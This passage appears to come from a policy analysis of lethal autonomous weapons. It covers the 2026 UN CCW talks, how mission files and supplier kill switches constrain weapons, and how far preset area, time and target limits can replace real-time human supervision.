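The draft also called on states to keep such weapons within "a defined perimeter" and use them only against military objects. It set no maximum size for the perimeter, so a whole province could qualify. The target rule was looser than the ICRC's, which covers only objects that are military by nature. The draft's rule would also allow attacks on objects that are military through their use, such as a lorry carrying shells.

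Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a working timer and no radio link could meet this provision. In 2021, by contrast, the ICRC called for both limits and timely human intervention. The draft did call for context-appropriate human judgment and control, so a government could argue that some uses needed more than a timer, but it did not make a live link compulsory.

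The measures were also worded more weakly than the draft's prohibitions. The draft said that states "should" ensure the measures, but it prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In practice, that prohibition could still impose many of the same limits, because a commander who sends a munition over a town for nine hours would have difficulty showing that anyone could anticipate its effects.

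### What the group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch later told governments that the report required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specified how people exercise them and what measures support them. He did not say whether those measures included the December draft's limits on area, duration and number of engagements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list these limits among the main deletions, which is weak evidence that the report kept them.

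According to Human Rights Watch, changes sought by Russia, the United States and others removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of the weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Losing "reliability" matters for preset limits because a geofence or self-destruct timer protects people only if it works. The general duty to limit a weapon's effects still gives states a reason to test such mechanisms, but a rule that named reliability would have made the need for testing harder to ignore.

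The adopted description of a lethal autonomous weapon system depends on what the system can do. According to a UN transcript, in den Bosch explained on the day of adoption how this applies when people choose a group of targets. A particular formation that the planners themselves have identified is a specific group. If the planners give the system only a class of targets and the system chooses which objects to attack, the weapon still fits the description. The munition in the example therefore counts as autonomous under this description, as it does under the Directive.

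Governments disagreed over when people have to make that choice. In another UN transcript, one delegation objects to draft wording about "the moment of engagement", arguing that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the specific target. That position is sensible for a missile fired at one identified warship, but it does not support an unwatched search for a class of objects, where the target is chosen after launch.

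In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari identifies another difficulty with the description. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. In a network, one drone might find a radar, a distant computer confirm it and a missile from elsewhere strike it, and the combination could change from one attack to the next. A geofence on the missile would then restrict only one part of the system, so planners would need limits that applied to every target the network could pass to a weapon.

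Before Turkey joined the consensus, its delegate stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. Governments that hold this view can accept the report and still rely on limits fixed before launch.

### What the Review Conference decided in November 2026

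The expert group asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse its elements and decide what should happen next. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. That is a majority of about 55%, but the CCW decides by consensus.

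The ICRC wanted governments to start negotiating a binding instrument in 2027, and wanted a ban on targeting people added to the group's elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules relatively soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

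The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group may recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

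The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Those states could start talks outside the CCW, where no single government would have a veto. A treaty negotiated there might require both preset limits and supervision, but it would not bind military powers that stayed out. Inside the CCW, those powers can stay in the talks until 2028 and refuse any rule that makes supervision compulsory.

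## Who sets the limits and who can change them

Whatever rules governments agree on, a weapon's actual limits are the values in its mission file, which a crew loads before launch. For the munition in the example, the file would hold the corners of the search area, the one-hour period, the library of radar emissions and the action to take when time runs out. A wrong entry confines the munition to the wrong place or time, and anyone who can change the file can change the limits.

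### From the commander's intent to the weapon

A commander starts with a purpose, such as suppressing the air defences around an airfield before a raid at 06:00. Intelligence staff list the enemy's radar types, their suspected positions and nearby civilian sites. Planners turn this into coordinates, times and a target profile. A second planner and a legal adviser check the draft, an officer with authority to order the attack approves it, and the crew loads it. Practice varies, and in a small drone unit two people might do all of this.

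Mistakes can enter at every step:

- A planner reads a latitude of 34°30′ and types 34.30 degrees, which moves that corner by about 22 km.
- Staff enter a ceasefire at 18:00 local time into software that runs on universal time. In a country three hours ahead, the munition disarms at 21:00.
- Someone marks the outline of a hospital as an area to stay inside instead of an area to avoid.
- The crew loads yesterday's file, which is complete and correctly formatted.

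Software can reject a search area beyond the munition's range, and a map display makes a 22 km error easy to spot, but neither helps much when a wrong value looks plausible. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American air controller reportedly changed the battery in his GPS device while calling in a strike. The device restarted showing its own position, which he passed to a bomber. The guidance system worked correctly, and the bomb killed three US soldiers and several Afghan allies.

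A second check, whether by a human or a sensor, adds little if it shares the first one's errors. In May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US officials said the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply agency, and that reviewers missed the error because their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China rejected this explanation.

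### Devitt's advance control directives

A mission file contains the planners' decisions but not their reasons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" that would record both. In it, a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do during a period when people cannot usefully intervene. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

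The commander would prepare it with lawyers, technical and operational specialists, and experts in simulation and decision-making. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down events too fast to follow and speeding up long, tedious searches. The commander who signs needs detailed knowledge of the weapon, while more senior officers need a good summary of the main decision points. Devitt lists nine kinds of content, shown here with invented entries for the radar-hunting munition.

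| Content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and weaknesses | Speed, endurance, sensors, vulnerability to false satellite signals |
| Operational context | Open farmland, wind below 10 m/s |
| Authorised missions and parameters | One area, one hour, listed air-defence radars |
| Governance and legal obligations | Rules of engagement, findings of the legal review |
| Commander's goals and risk preferences | Miss a radar rather than search near a village |
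| Responsibility | Manufacturer for the functions it designed, commander for the behaviour he or she authorised |
| Safety procedures | Disarm if navigation becomes unreliable |
| Damaged systems | Which unit recovers an unexploded munition |
| Records | Data to keep for review after the mission |

Some armed forces already have much of this information. In 2019, Australia told the UN expert talks that its controls run from design and legal review, through government approval of a deployment, to targeting permissions for a particular use, with a trail of decisions that auditors can follow. Devitt suggests that a directive could draw on these stages. After a bad strike, investigators could then establish whether the commander had considered and accepted the risk or had never thought of it.

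Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Extensive evidence shows that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter to patients, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. She replies that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not reconsider the agreement. This makes a directive easier to carry out, but it does not solve the problem of changing circumstances. When refugees stop beside the radar, the munition endangers them by keeping to the plan.

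Devitt also argues that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information cannot be properly responsible for the decision, and she warns against treating approval as box-ticking. Writing the first directive for a weapon would take a lot of work. For later ones, the force could reuse material from a library of earlier directives, which would save time but also tempt busy staff to copy an old search area or risk assessment into a new mission.

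### Protecting the file against alteration

An approved file can still change on its way to the launcher, through malicious software, a careless edit or a crew that wants a larger search area. A digital signature can reveal such changes. The approving officer's device uses a secret key to compute a signature from the contents of the file. The weapon stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If even one digit of a coordinate changes, the check fails and the weapon does not arm. The file also needs a mission number and an expiry time so that the weapon can reject an old file whose signature is still valid.

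A force can require two signatures, for example from a planner and a commander who each hold their own key, so that neither can widen the search area alone. This protection disappears if one of them keeps both keys, and it does little if the second person signs without reading.

Anyone who can replace the public key inside the weapon can approve their own files. Designers can store the key in a chip that erases itself when someone opens the casing, and the Directive requires appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms. A log should record who drafted, signed and loaded each version. If each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, a later change to any entry will show, as long as somebody else holds a copy. A loitering munition destroys its own log when it attacks, so the launcher or headquarters has to keep one anyway.

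US nuclear weapons have coded locks called permissive action links, which prevent anyone from activating a weapon without the right code. A weapon's guards do not need the code, so stealing the weapon is not enough to use it. A signed mission file similarly separates possession of a weapon from authority to use it, but it also restricts where and against what the weapon may be used. Nuclear locks protect a small number of weapons that almost never leave storage for use, whereas an army that launches hundreds of munitions a day would have to distribute keys widely, which makes theft and careless handling more likely.

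### Orders, users and suppliers

Signatures and locks can show that an order is genuine, but not that it is lawful. If a commander who wants to terrorise a town enters it as the search area, with a target profile that matches buses, the geofence will keep the munition over the town and the timer will end the attack on schedule. Preset limits guard against a weapon straying from its orders, but they guard against unlawful orders only if someone other than the user controls a limit that the user cannot widen.

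| Type of limit | Example | Who can widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission setting | One district for one hour | The unit, in its next mission file |
| Setting under a higher key | No target profile for lorries | The headquarters that holds the key |
| Limit built in by a supplier | A launcher that rejects a long-range missile | The supplier, or a user able to rebuild the electronics |
| Limit in an outside service | A satellite link that fails above a set speed | Whoever runs the service, even during a mission |

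A key held by headquarters can stop a rogue unit but not a government that orders unlawful attacks. A legal adviser with a separate key can refuse to sign, if independent enough to resist the pressure. To restrain the whole armed force, someone outside it has to hold the control, and in practice that is most likely to be a supplier. The cases below show how suppliers use such control, though they involve launchers and communications rather than autonomous weapons.

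#### HIMARS launchers in Ukraine

HIMARS is an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Ukrainian News' *U.S. Secretly Modified HIMARS To Prevent Ukraine From Firing At Russia* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 5 December 2022 that the United States had secretly altered the 20 launchers it had sent Ukraine since June. According to The War Zone's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*, the change blocked every version of ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to about 300 km. DW reported that the rockets Ukraine did receive reached about 80 km. US officials feared that Ukraine would strike deep inside Russia and widen the war. They would not tell Task & Purpose whether they had altered the launchers or whether this was technically possible.

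If the report is right, the alteration limited how far the launchers could fire, not where they could fire from or at. A launcher 10 km from the border could still fire an 80 km rocket about 70 km into Russia. Ukraine had no ATACMS at the time, so the alteration was a second barrier to firing them. The United States later supplied some, and Ukraine fired them in October 2023. By then, the United States must have either reversed the alteration or found a launcher without it.

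#### Starlink near Crimea and on Russian drones

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, connects many Ukrainian drones to their operators. SpaceX can restrict the service by place, speed or terminal while a drone is in the air, so these restrictions are not preset limits in the strict sense. In September 2022, Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with remotely controlled boats full of explosives. Hindustan Times' *Is US limiting Starlink in Ukraine?* reports that Musk refused to activate the service there. He wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". Warships are military objectives, so this limit reflected SpaceX's judgment about escalation and had little to do with protecting civilians.

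In early 2026, restrictions on Starlink worked in Ukraine's favour. Russian forces had acquired Starlink terminals through intermediaries and put some on attack drones. On 27 January, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. The Insider's *No connection* reports that by 31 January Ukraine had introduced a cap that blocked signals above 90 km/h, and that on 2 February it announced a "whitelist" of approved terminals, which restricted access by user instead of by place. A geofence was not enough because both armies used Starlink in the contested areas, so cutting off an area would have cut off Ukrainian units too, according to Fakti.bg's *The enemy is in a disaster!*, which cites Business Insider.

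#### The speed limits of October and November 2026

In mid-October 2026, the restrictions affected Ukraine itself. Connections through Starlink and its military version, Starshield, began to fail above about 160 km/h. *Ukraine says Starlink back to normal after week of throttling* (2026) reports that Ukraine cancelled some operations and had more difficulty intercepting Russian attack drones. On 24 October, the defence ministry recorded connections working above 400 km/h again.

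New limits followed in November. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites military sources who said the limits were hampering Ukraine's strikes. The limits also weakened Ukraine's defence, because interceptors need the same fast connection and a supplier who restricts speed and location cannot tell an interception from an attack. *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield* (UA.News) quotes President Zelensky as saying that Ukraine could no longer intercept Shahed attack drones over occupied territory, and that it was often too late to do so once they had crossed into territory Ukraine controls.

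Nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the Starshield limits. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops* (Krasnolutska) reports that President Trump denied ordering the limits. Some US officials blamed Musk, according to *Top Democrat lawmaker threatens to block SpaceX's federal funding* (Hindustan Times). Musk wrote, "We simply enforced our terms" (quoted in Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (Indian Express) explains that he meant the commercial service and denied responsibility for Starshield. Signed orders and a shared log would quickly settle a dispute like this.

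### Expiry dates and location locks for missiles

In 2014, the militant group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and large stocks of American equipment. Zittrain (2014) responded in *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, an essay for Scientific American, by proposing expiry dates for weapons. A tank or a Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile, would work after a set date only if it received a coded renewal signal by satellite. Renewal would be automatic unless, for example, someone had stolen the weapon. A summary apparently by Zittrain, in Slashdot's *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, suggests renewing tanks about every six months and letting crews enter the code by hand.

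If a weapon needs a new code every six months, one stolen at a random moment would keep working for three months on average. A monthly code would cut this to about two weeks, but the rightful owner would have to renew it twelve times a year instead of twice, and missing a renewal could leave a unit defenceless.

Zittrain also mentions an analyst's suggestion to fit Stinger missiles for Syrian rebels with GPS limits, so that they would not work outside that conflict. Commenters on the security blog post *Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014) objected that GPS jammers cost only a couple of hundred dollars. An air force can use a jammer to protect its aircraft if the missile needs a GPS signal to fire, and a smuggler can use one to unlock the missile if it fires without a signal.

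The switch's protection depends on who holds it. If the army that receives the weapons holds it, the switch protects against theft but not against crimes by that army. A supplying government that held the switch could also stop the recipient from misusing the weapons. Zittrain considers giving the switch to the UN Security Council, though he expects vetoes to block its use in most cases.

### Dependence and a new point of attack

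A recipient has good reason to fear a switch that someone else controls. The supplier may change its policy in the middle of a war, or an enemy may steal the codes and disable a whole army's missiles at once. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the US Congress wrote that after the Starshield restrictions, customers should conclude that American technology is "at best, unreliable". Even the US government may lack control. Representative Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, objected to funding systems that "the government will not fully control".

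Supporters can reply that recipients already depend on their suppliers for ammunition and spare parts. In 2022, the United States could deny Ukraine ATACMS by not sending any. Designers can also reduce the danger of attack by giving each batch of weapons its own key and by letting authority expire slowly, which gives the owner time to repair a fault. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) argues that the cost objection weakens as the weapon becomes more expensive, since a lock adds relatively little to the price of a strategic drone.

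This reply works best for limits that the supplier fixes before delivery and explains to the buyer. It is much weaker when an outsider can use a remote switch or cut off a communications service at any moment. If a supplier withholds new missiles, the army still has the ones it already owns, but a remote switch can disable those in the middle of a battle.

Outside control may also fail to restrain users. Zittrain worried that governments would export more weapons because they trusted the switches, and that buyers would then bypass the switches. In November 2026, the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point said that Ukraine had found a way around the restrictions on using Starshield over Russia, according to UA.News.

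## How far preset limits can replace real-time oversight

A person who watches a munition after launch can keep it within its bounds, notice changes around the target, judge doubtful cases, revoke the order to attack, and spot an error before it repeats. Preset limits can keep the munition within its bounds without that person, and they make changes and doubtful cases rarer. But they are little help in revoking an order or stopping an error from repeating.

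### What a watching human contributes

| Job | Geographic limit | Time limit | Target limit | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapon in bounds | Turns it back or ends the flight at the edge | Ends the search on schedule | Rejects objects that do not match | Little, unless a mechanism fails |
| Notice change | A small, isolated area sees fewer changes | A short search leaves less time for them | Registers only what the sensors measure | Refugees who stop beside a radar |
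| Judge doubtful cases | Can leave out places where they are common | Can avoid busy hours | A narrow profile rejects more of them | A tank whose crew is trying to surrender |
| Revoke the order | No help | The order lapses, but only at the set time | No help | A ceasefire agreed after launch |
| Stop a repeated error | Confines the errors to one area | Ends them eventually | No help if the profile is the cause | Grounding a faulty type of weapon |

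Software can compare a position with a boundary many times a second without fatigue, and US rocket ranges have already transferred this task to onboard systems. A supervisor can still help if they have separate evidence of the munition's position. For example, the camera may show a river that should be 5 km away, which suggests that an enemy is feeding false signals to the navigation receiver.

Preset limits deal with changing circumstances and doubtful cases by making them less likely to arise. If a munition searches an empty field for ten minutes, refugees are unlikely to arrive in that time, but if they do, it will attack anyway.

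Scharre retells a case from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo in which a person diverted a weapon after launch. An American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates that headquarters had supplied for a mobile radar in Serbia, and steered it using the infrared picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

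A weapon guided only by those coordinates would have hit the church while staying within its area and time limits. A target limit might have saved the church, because an anti-radar seeker would have had nothing to home in on unless a radar was transmitting nearby. The case is strong evidence against relying on area and time limits alone, but weaker evidence against relying on all three limits together.

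A time limit ends an order only when it expires. If a ceasefire begins at a random moment during a search, half the search time remains on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour limit and four and a half hours for a nine-hour limit.

### How the three limits combine

A simple formula shows how the limits work together against one kind of error, in which the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target:

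expected wrong attacks ≈ r × A × T × p

Here r is the number of civilian vehicles arriving per square kilometre per hour, A is the search area, T is the search time in hours, and p is the share of civilian vehicles that the weapon wrongly matches. The expected number cannot exceed the number of munitions carried.

Suppose 0.5 civilian vehicles arrive per km² per hour, the area is 10 km², the search lasts two hours and the weapon wrongly identifies 1% of them as targets. The expected number of wrong attacks is 0.5 × 10 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the search lasts 24 hours, the expected number rises to 1.2, and the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − e<sup>−1.2</sup>, or about 70%.

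| Mission | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km², 2 hours, 1% wrongly matched | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 km², 24 hours, 1% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 1 km², 24 hours, 1% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 10 km², 24 hours, 0.1% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 10 km², 24 hours, 1%, with a supervisor who stops nine in ten wrong attacks | 0.12 | 11% |

Because the factors multiply, planners can compensate for one weak limit by tightening another. In this model, cutting the area to a tenth, improving the software tenfold and adding a good supervisor each have the same effect. The table's figures apply to an aircraft with several missiles. A loitering munition with one warhead can make at most one wrong attack, so it would average 0.7 such attacks over 24 hours rather than 1.2.

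The model assumes that vehicles arrive at random and at a steady rate, that the weapon checks each one once, and that it keeps searching until time runs out. It leaves out vehicles already in the area at launch. If the weapon checks each vehicle five times and its errors are independent, the chance of a wrong match per vehicle rises from 1% to almost 5%. Traffic can matter more than the size of the area. Moving the same 10 km² search area from farmland to a district with 20 times as many arrivals would raise the expected number of wrong attacks in a two-hour search from 0.1 to 2.

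The formula also leaves out harm to people near a correctly identified target, such as the refugees beside the radar.

The most dangerous assumption in replacing real-time oversight with preset limits is that errors are independent. Suppose a force launches 100 single-warhead munitions, each with a 10% chance of a wrong attack. If the errors are independent, there will be 10 wrong attacks on average, and usually between 4 and 16. If there is instead a 10% chance of a software flaw that causes every munition to make a wrong attack, the average is still 10, but the number is either zero or 100.

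### Scharre's argument about damage before correction

In his 2016 report, Scharre argues that militaries should weigh how much damage a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it, which he calls its damage potential. This potential depends on the warhead, the surroundings, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's reach, and the time between failure and correction. He wants forces to add it up across all weapons of the same type in use at once, because they probably share flaws.

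Such flaws do get through testing. Scharre reports that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific.

He compares four weapons that could all use the same seeker and software to attack radars. The two drones are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Damage if the software mistakes other objects for enemy radars |
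|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The crew | At most one wrong target, after which the crew can stop firing |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | At most one wrong target per munition, but the crew may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | A remote operator | At most one stray missile at a time, because the operator approves each target |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Wrong attacks until the missiles run out |

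Scharre likens a human who approves each attack to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. The human might not prevent the first error but can stop it from cascading. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, for instance, people changed how they used the system.

In the example of 100 munitions, suppose the crew launches five at a time and an officer checks the results before allowing the next five. If all the munitions share a flaw, the officer can stop after five wrong attacks instead of 100, which cuts the average number of wrong attacks from 10 to 0.5. The officer does not have to watch any munition in flight, but does need reliable reports and a commander willing to wait for them. People can therefore do part of the oversight between launches when the weapons are single-use, but not when an aircraft carries eight missiles and attacks without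 human approval.

Damage potential does not measure how likely a failure is, which Scharre also considers. He accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one controlled by a human, but doubts that anyone can estimate very small risks well. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Even a correct estimate can mislead, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft may seem safe but means about 100 such attacks in a million encounters.

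His argument also partly supports preset limits, because limits on reach, duration and ammunition reduce damage potential without needing a radio link. A munition with one warhead and one hour to search may do less harm than a supervised drone with eight missiles, if the supervisor is slow to understand what is going wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open.

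### How well people supervise machines

The case for supervision is weaker if supervisors simply accept a machine's output. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on automation more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was well tested or still in testing.

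Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they could. When the advice came from AI, people with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most willing to follow it. Their predicted rate of changing answers was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most.

These figures count changes after both good and bad advice, so they do not measure how often AI misled people. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

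Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source was well tested, which made almost no difference to the public.

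The cadets' results are encouraging evidence that trained people can resist bad advice, but they do not prove that training was the reason. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, all came from one institution, and already knew more about AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. That figure probably includes many rounds in which participants already agreed with the advice and had no reason to change their answer, because the number of rounds they counted is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

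Neither experiment tested the mistake that matters most for a supervisor, failing to step in when no alarm sounds. Participants also had no lives at stake, and they formed their own opinion before seeing the advice, while a weapon's supervisor often sees the software's classification first.

#### One person, many machines

Supervision gets harder as the number of weapons grows. A common estimate of how many machines one person can handle, called fan-out, divides the average time a machine runs before it needs attention by the time that attention takes. *FleetScape* (2026) used this formula to estimate that one pilot could manage about 10 drones in an inspection task, then tested pilots with 5, 10 and 15.

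This estimate can be too high for weapons. Suppose each munition finds a possible target every 20 minutes on average, and the supervisor needs one minute to judge it. The formula gives 20 munitions per supervisor. But if targets appear at random, about half of them would appear while the supervisor was busy with another. Even with ten munitions, about a third would. If the munitions attack unless somebody stops them, nobody would judge those targets before the attack. If the munitions wait for approval, the supervisor can judge the targets in turn, though some may escape.

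In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked for the colour of the one that vanished. Small changes in number from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but sudden large increases lowered it. A supervisor who takes over another ten munitions from a colleague may therefore perform worse just after the handover. The evidence is modest because the participants were not trained operators and only had to spot a missing dot.

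One person can supervise more robots by setting goals for the group instead of judging every action. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the workload repeatedly exceeded an overload threshold. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme that divided the work among five roles, including a commander, someone who turned the plan into tactics, and someone who monitored the network and the condition of individual machines. A person supervising 100 armed robots could probably recall them all after a ceasefire, but could not check what is beside each target.

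### Open sea, front line and city

How much a supervisor adds depends heavily on the setting. Defense One (2015) says autonomous systems work best in predictable surroundings, on tasks with a clear right answer such as landing an aircraft on a carrier, but can be brittle elsewhere. The formula gives a rough idea of how much a supervisor adds in different settings. The arrival rates below are invented for illustration, and every case assumes that the weapon wrongly matches 1% of civilian ships or vehicles.

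| Setting | Civilian arrivals per km² per hour | Search | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, against warships | 0.001 ships | 1,000 km² for 2 hours | 0.02 |
| Front line with few civilians | 0.05 vehicles | 10 km² for 2 hours | 0.01 |
| City | 200 vehicles | 1 km² for 15 minutes | 0.5 |

#### Open sea

Preset limits can replace most real-time oversight at sea because warships are military by nature, planners can avoid shipping lanes, and there are no houses near the target. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons aimed at military vehicles could probably be used lawfully today where there are no civilians, such as undersea, if forces restrict them enough in time and space. Supervision is also especially difficult undersea because radio works poorly in water.

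Even when few errors are expected, a single mistaken attack on a ferry could kill hundreds of people. An attack on the correct target could also do serious harm. During a crisis, a drone ordered to attack enemy warships could correctly identify one and start a war that its government was trying to avoid. None of the three limits would prevent this, so people need a way to revoke the order during a long patrol before fighting has begun.

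#### Front line

On a front line that most civilians have left, the main risks are to friendly troops, medical vehicles and the few residents who stayed. Both armies may use the same types of tank, and a geofence drawn around enemy positions in the morning may contain friendly soldiers by noon. Limiting the weapon to short searches a few kilometres behind the enemy's forward positions reduces these risks considerably, provided headquarters knows where its own units are.

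Jamming is often heavy at the front, but it does not always make supervision impossible. Scharre points out that capable forces can use jam-resistant links with limited range and bandwidth, so a person in a nearby vehicle could still approve attacks. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Relying on preset limits alone is therefore easier to justify for a munition that flies beyond the reach of such links than for one that searches nearby.

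#### City

In a city, a weapon can do little within limits tight enough to protect civilians. The search of 1 km² could last only 18 seconds if the expected number of wrong attacks were to match the front line's 0.01. Many military objects in a city are ordinary buildings and vehicles that an army has taken over, and people live next to nearly all military objects there. A supervisor may also misjudge these objects, but can at least see a queue outside a bakery and call off the attack.

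Preset limits can replace real-time oversight more readily in defence against incoming rockets and shells, because these are easy to distinguish from civilian objects and leave only seconds to react. The US C-RAM system, which shoots them down over bases, automatically creates no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft, but an operator still confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round before the system fires.

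### The case for relying on limits

Preset limits do not need a radio link or an alert supervisor, so they still work when an enemy jams communications or one person has 20 munitions to watch. Planners can also spend hours before launch setting the limits with maps, intelligence reports and a lawyer's advice, while a supervisor may have only seconds to decide whether to intervene.

Armed forces have long accepted that circumstances may change after they fire. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that for most of the history of ranged weapons, people have treated harm from an unforeseen change as terrible but not immoral if those who fired did their best with what they knew. Devitt adds that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to have its effect and what might go wrong before then, so this defence, like the comparison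 with artillery, is much weaker for a weapon that searches for several hours.

A weapon without a communications link also gives hackers one less way in. Scharre grants this but considers it a strange reason to choose full autonomy. Malicious software can still enter during maintenance, and nobody can then regain control of the weapon without a link.

Defenders of limits can also point to overall results. If autonomous weapons with tight limits killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, requiring a supervisor could lead to more deaths wherever it forced armies back to cruder weapons. Defense One poses a similar puzzle about self-driving cars that cut deaths by 90%, where a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining 10%. Nobody has yet published the comparison of civilian deaths needed to test this argument for weapons.

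### The case against

People can write limits only for dangers they have thought of. In September 1983, an automated Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would not consist of five missiles and reported a malfunction. As Scharre recounts, satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov did not need a rule about implausibly small attacks to doubt the warning, but programmers would have had to foresee the problem to write one.

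Critics can accept that people supervise badly and still object to removing them. A supervisor who stops only one wrong attack in three is better than none, as long as planners don't set looser limits because someone is watching. If they double the search area and wrong attacks rise in proportion, the expected number of wrong attacks will be a third higher than with no supervisor and the original area. Forces should therefore compare a supervisor and the limits set with one in place against the limits they would set without one.

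Limits can also loosen over time. A commander whose one-hour searches have gone well will find it easy to ask for two hours, and under the formula each step adds only a little risk. Several steps can make a cautious mission dangerous without anyone making a decision that seems reckless.

These arguments are strongest when the operator has a working link to the weapon. Without one, critics have to show that using another weapon or calling off the attack would be better than relying on preset limits, which is easy to show in a city but much harder on the open sea.

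### Designs in between

| Design | What the person does | What happens if the link fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable mission | Extends a short search every few minutes | The search ends | An enemy can stop the mission by jamming |
| Approval in doubtful cases | Judges targets that the software is unsure of | The weapon skips them | Confident errors never reach the person |
| Minimum decision time | Has a guaranteed pause before approving | The weapon waits or aborts | The pause may be too short to check anything |
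| Onboard abort | Sets the conditions before launch | The weapon can still abort | The sensors may miss what matters |

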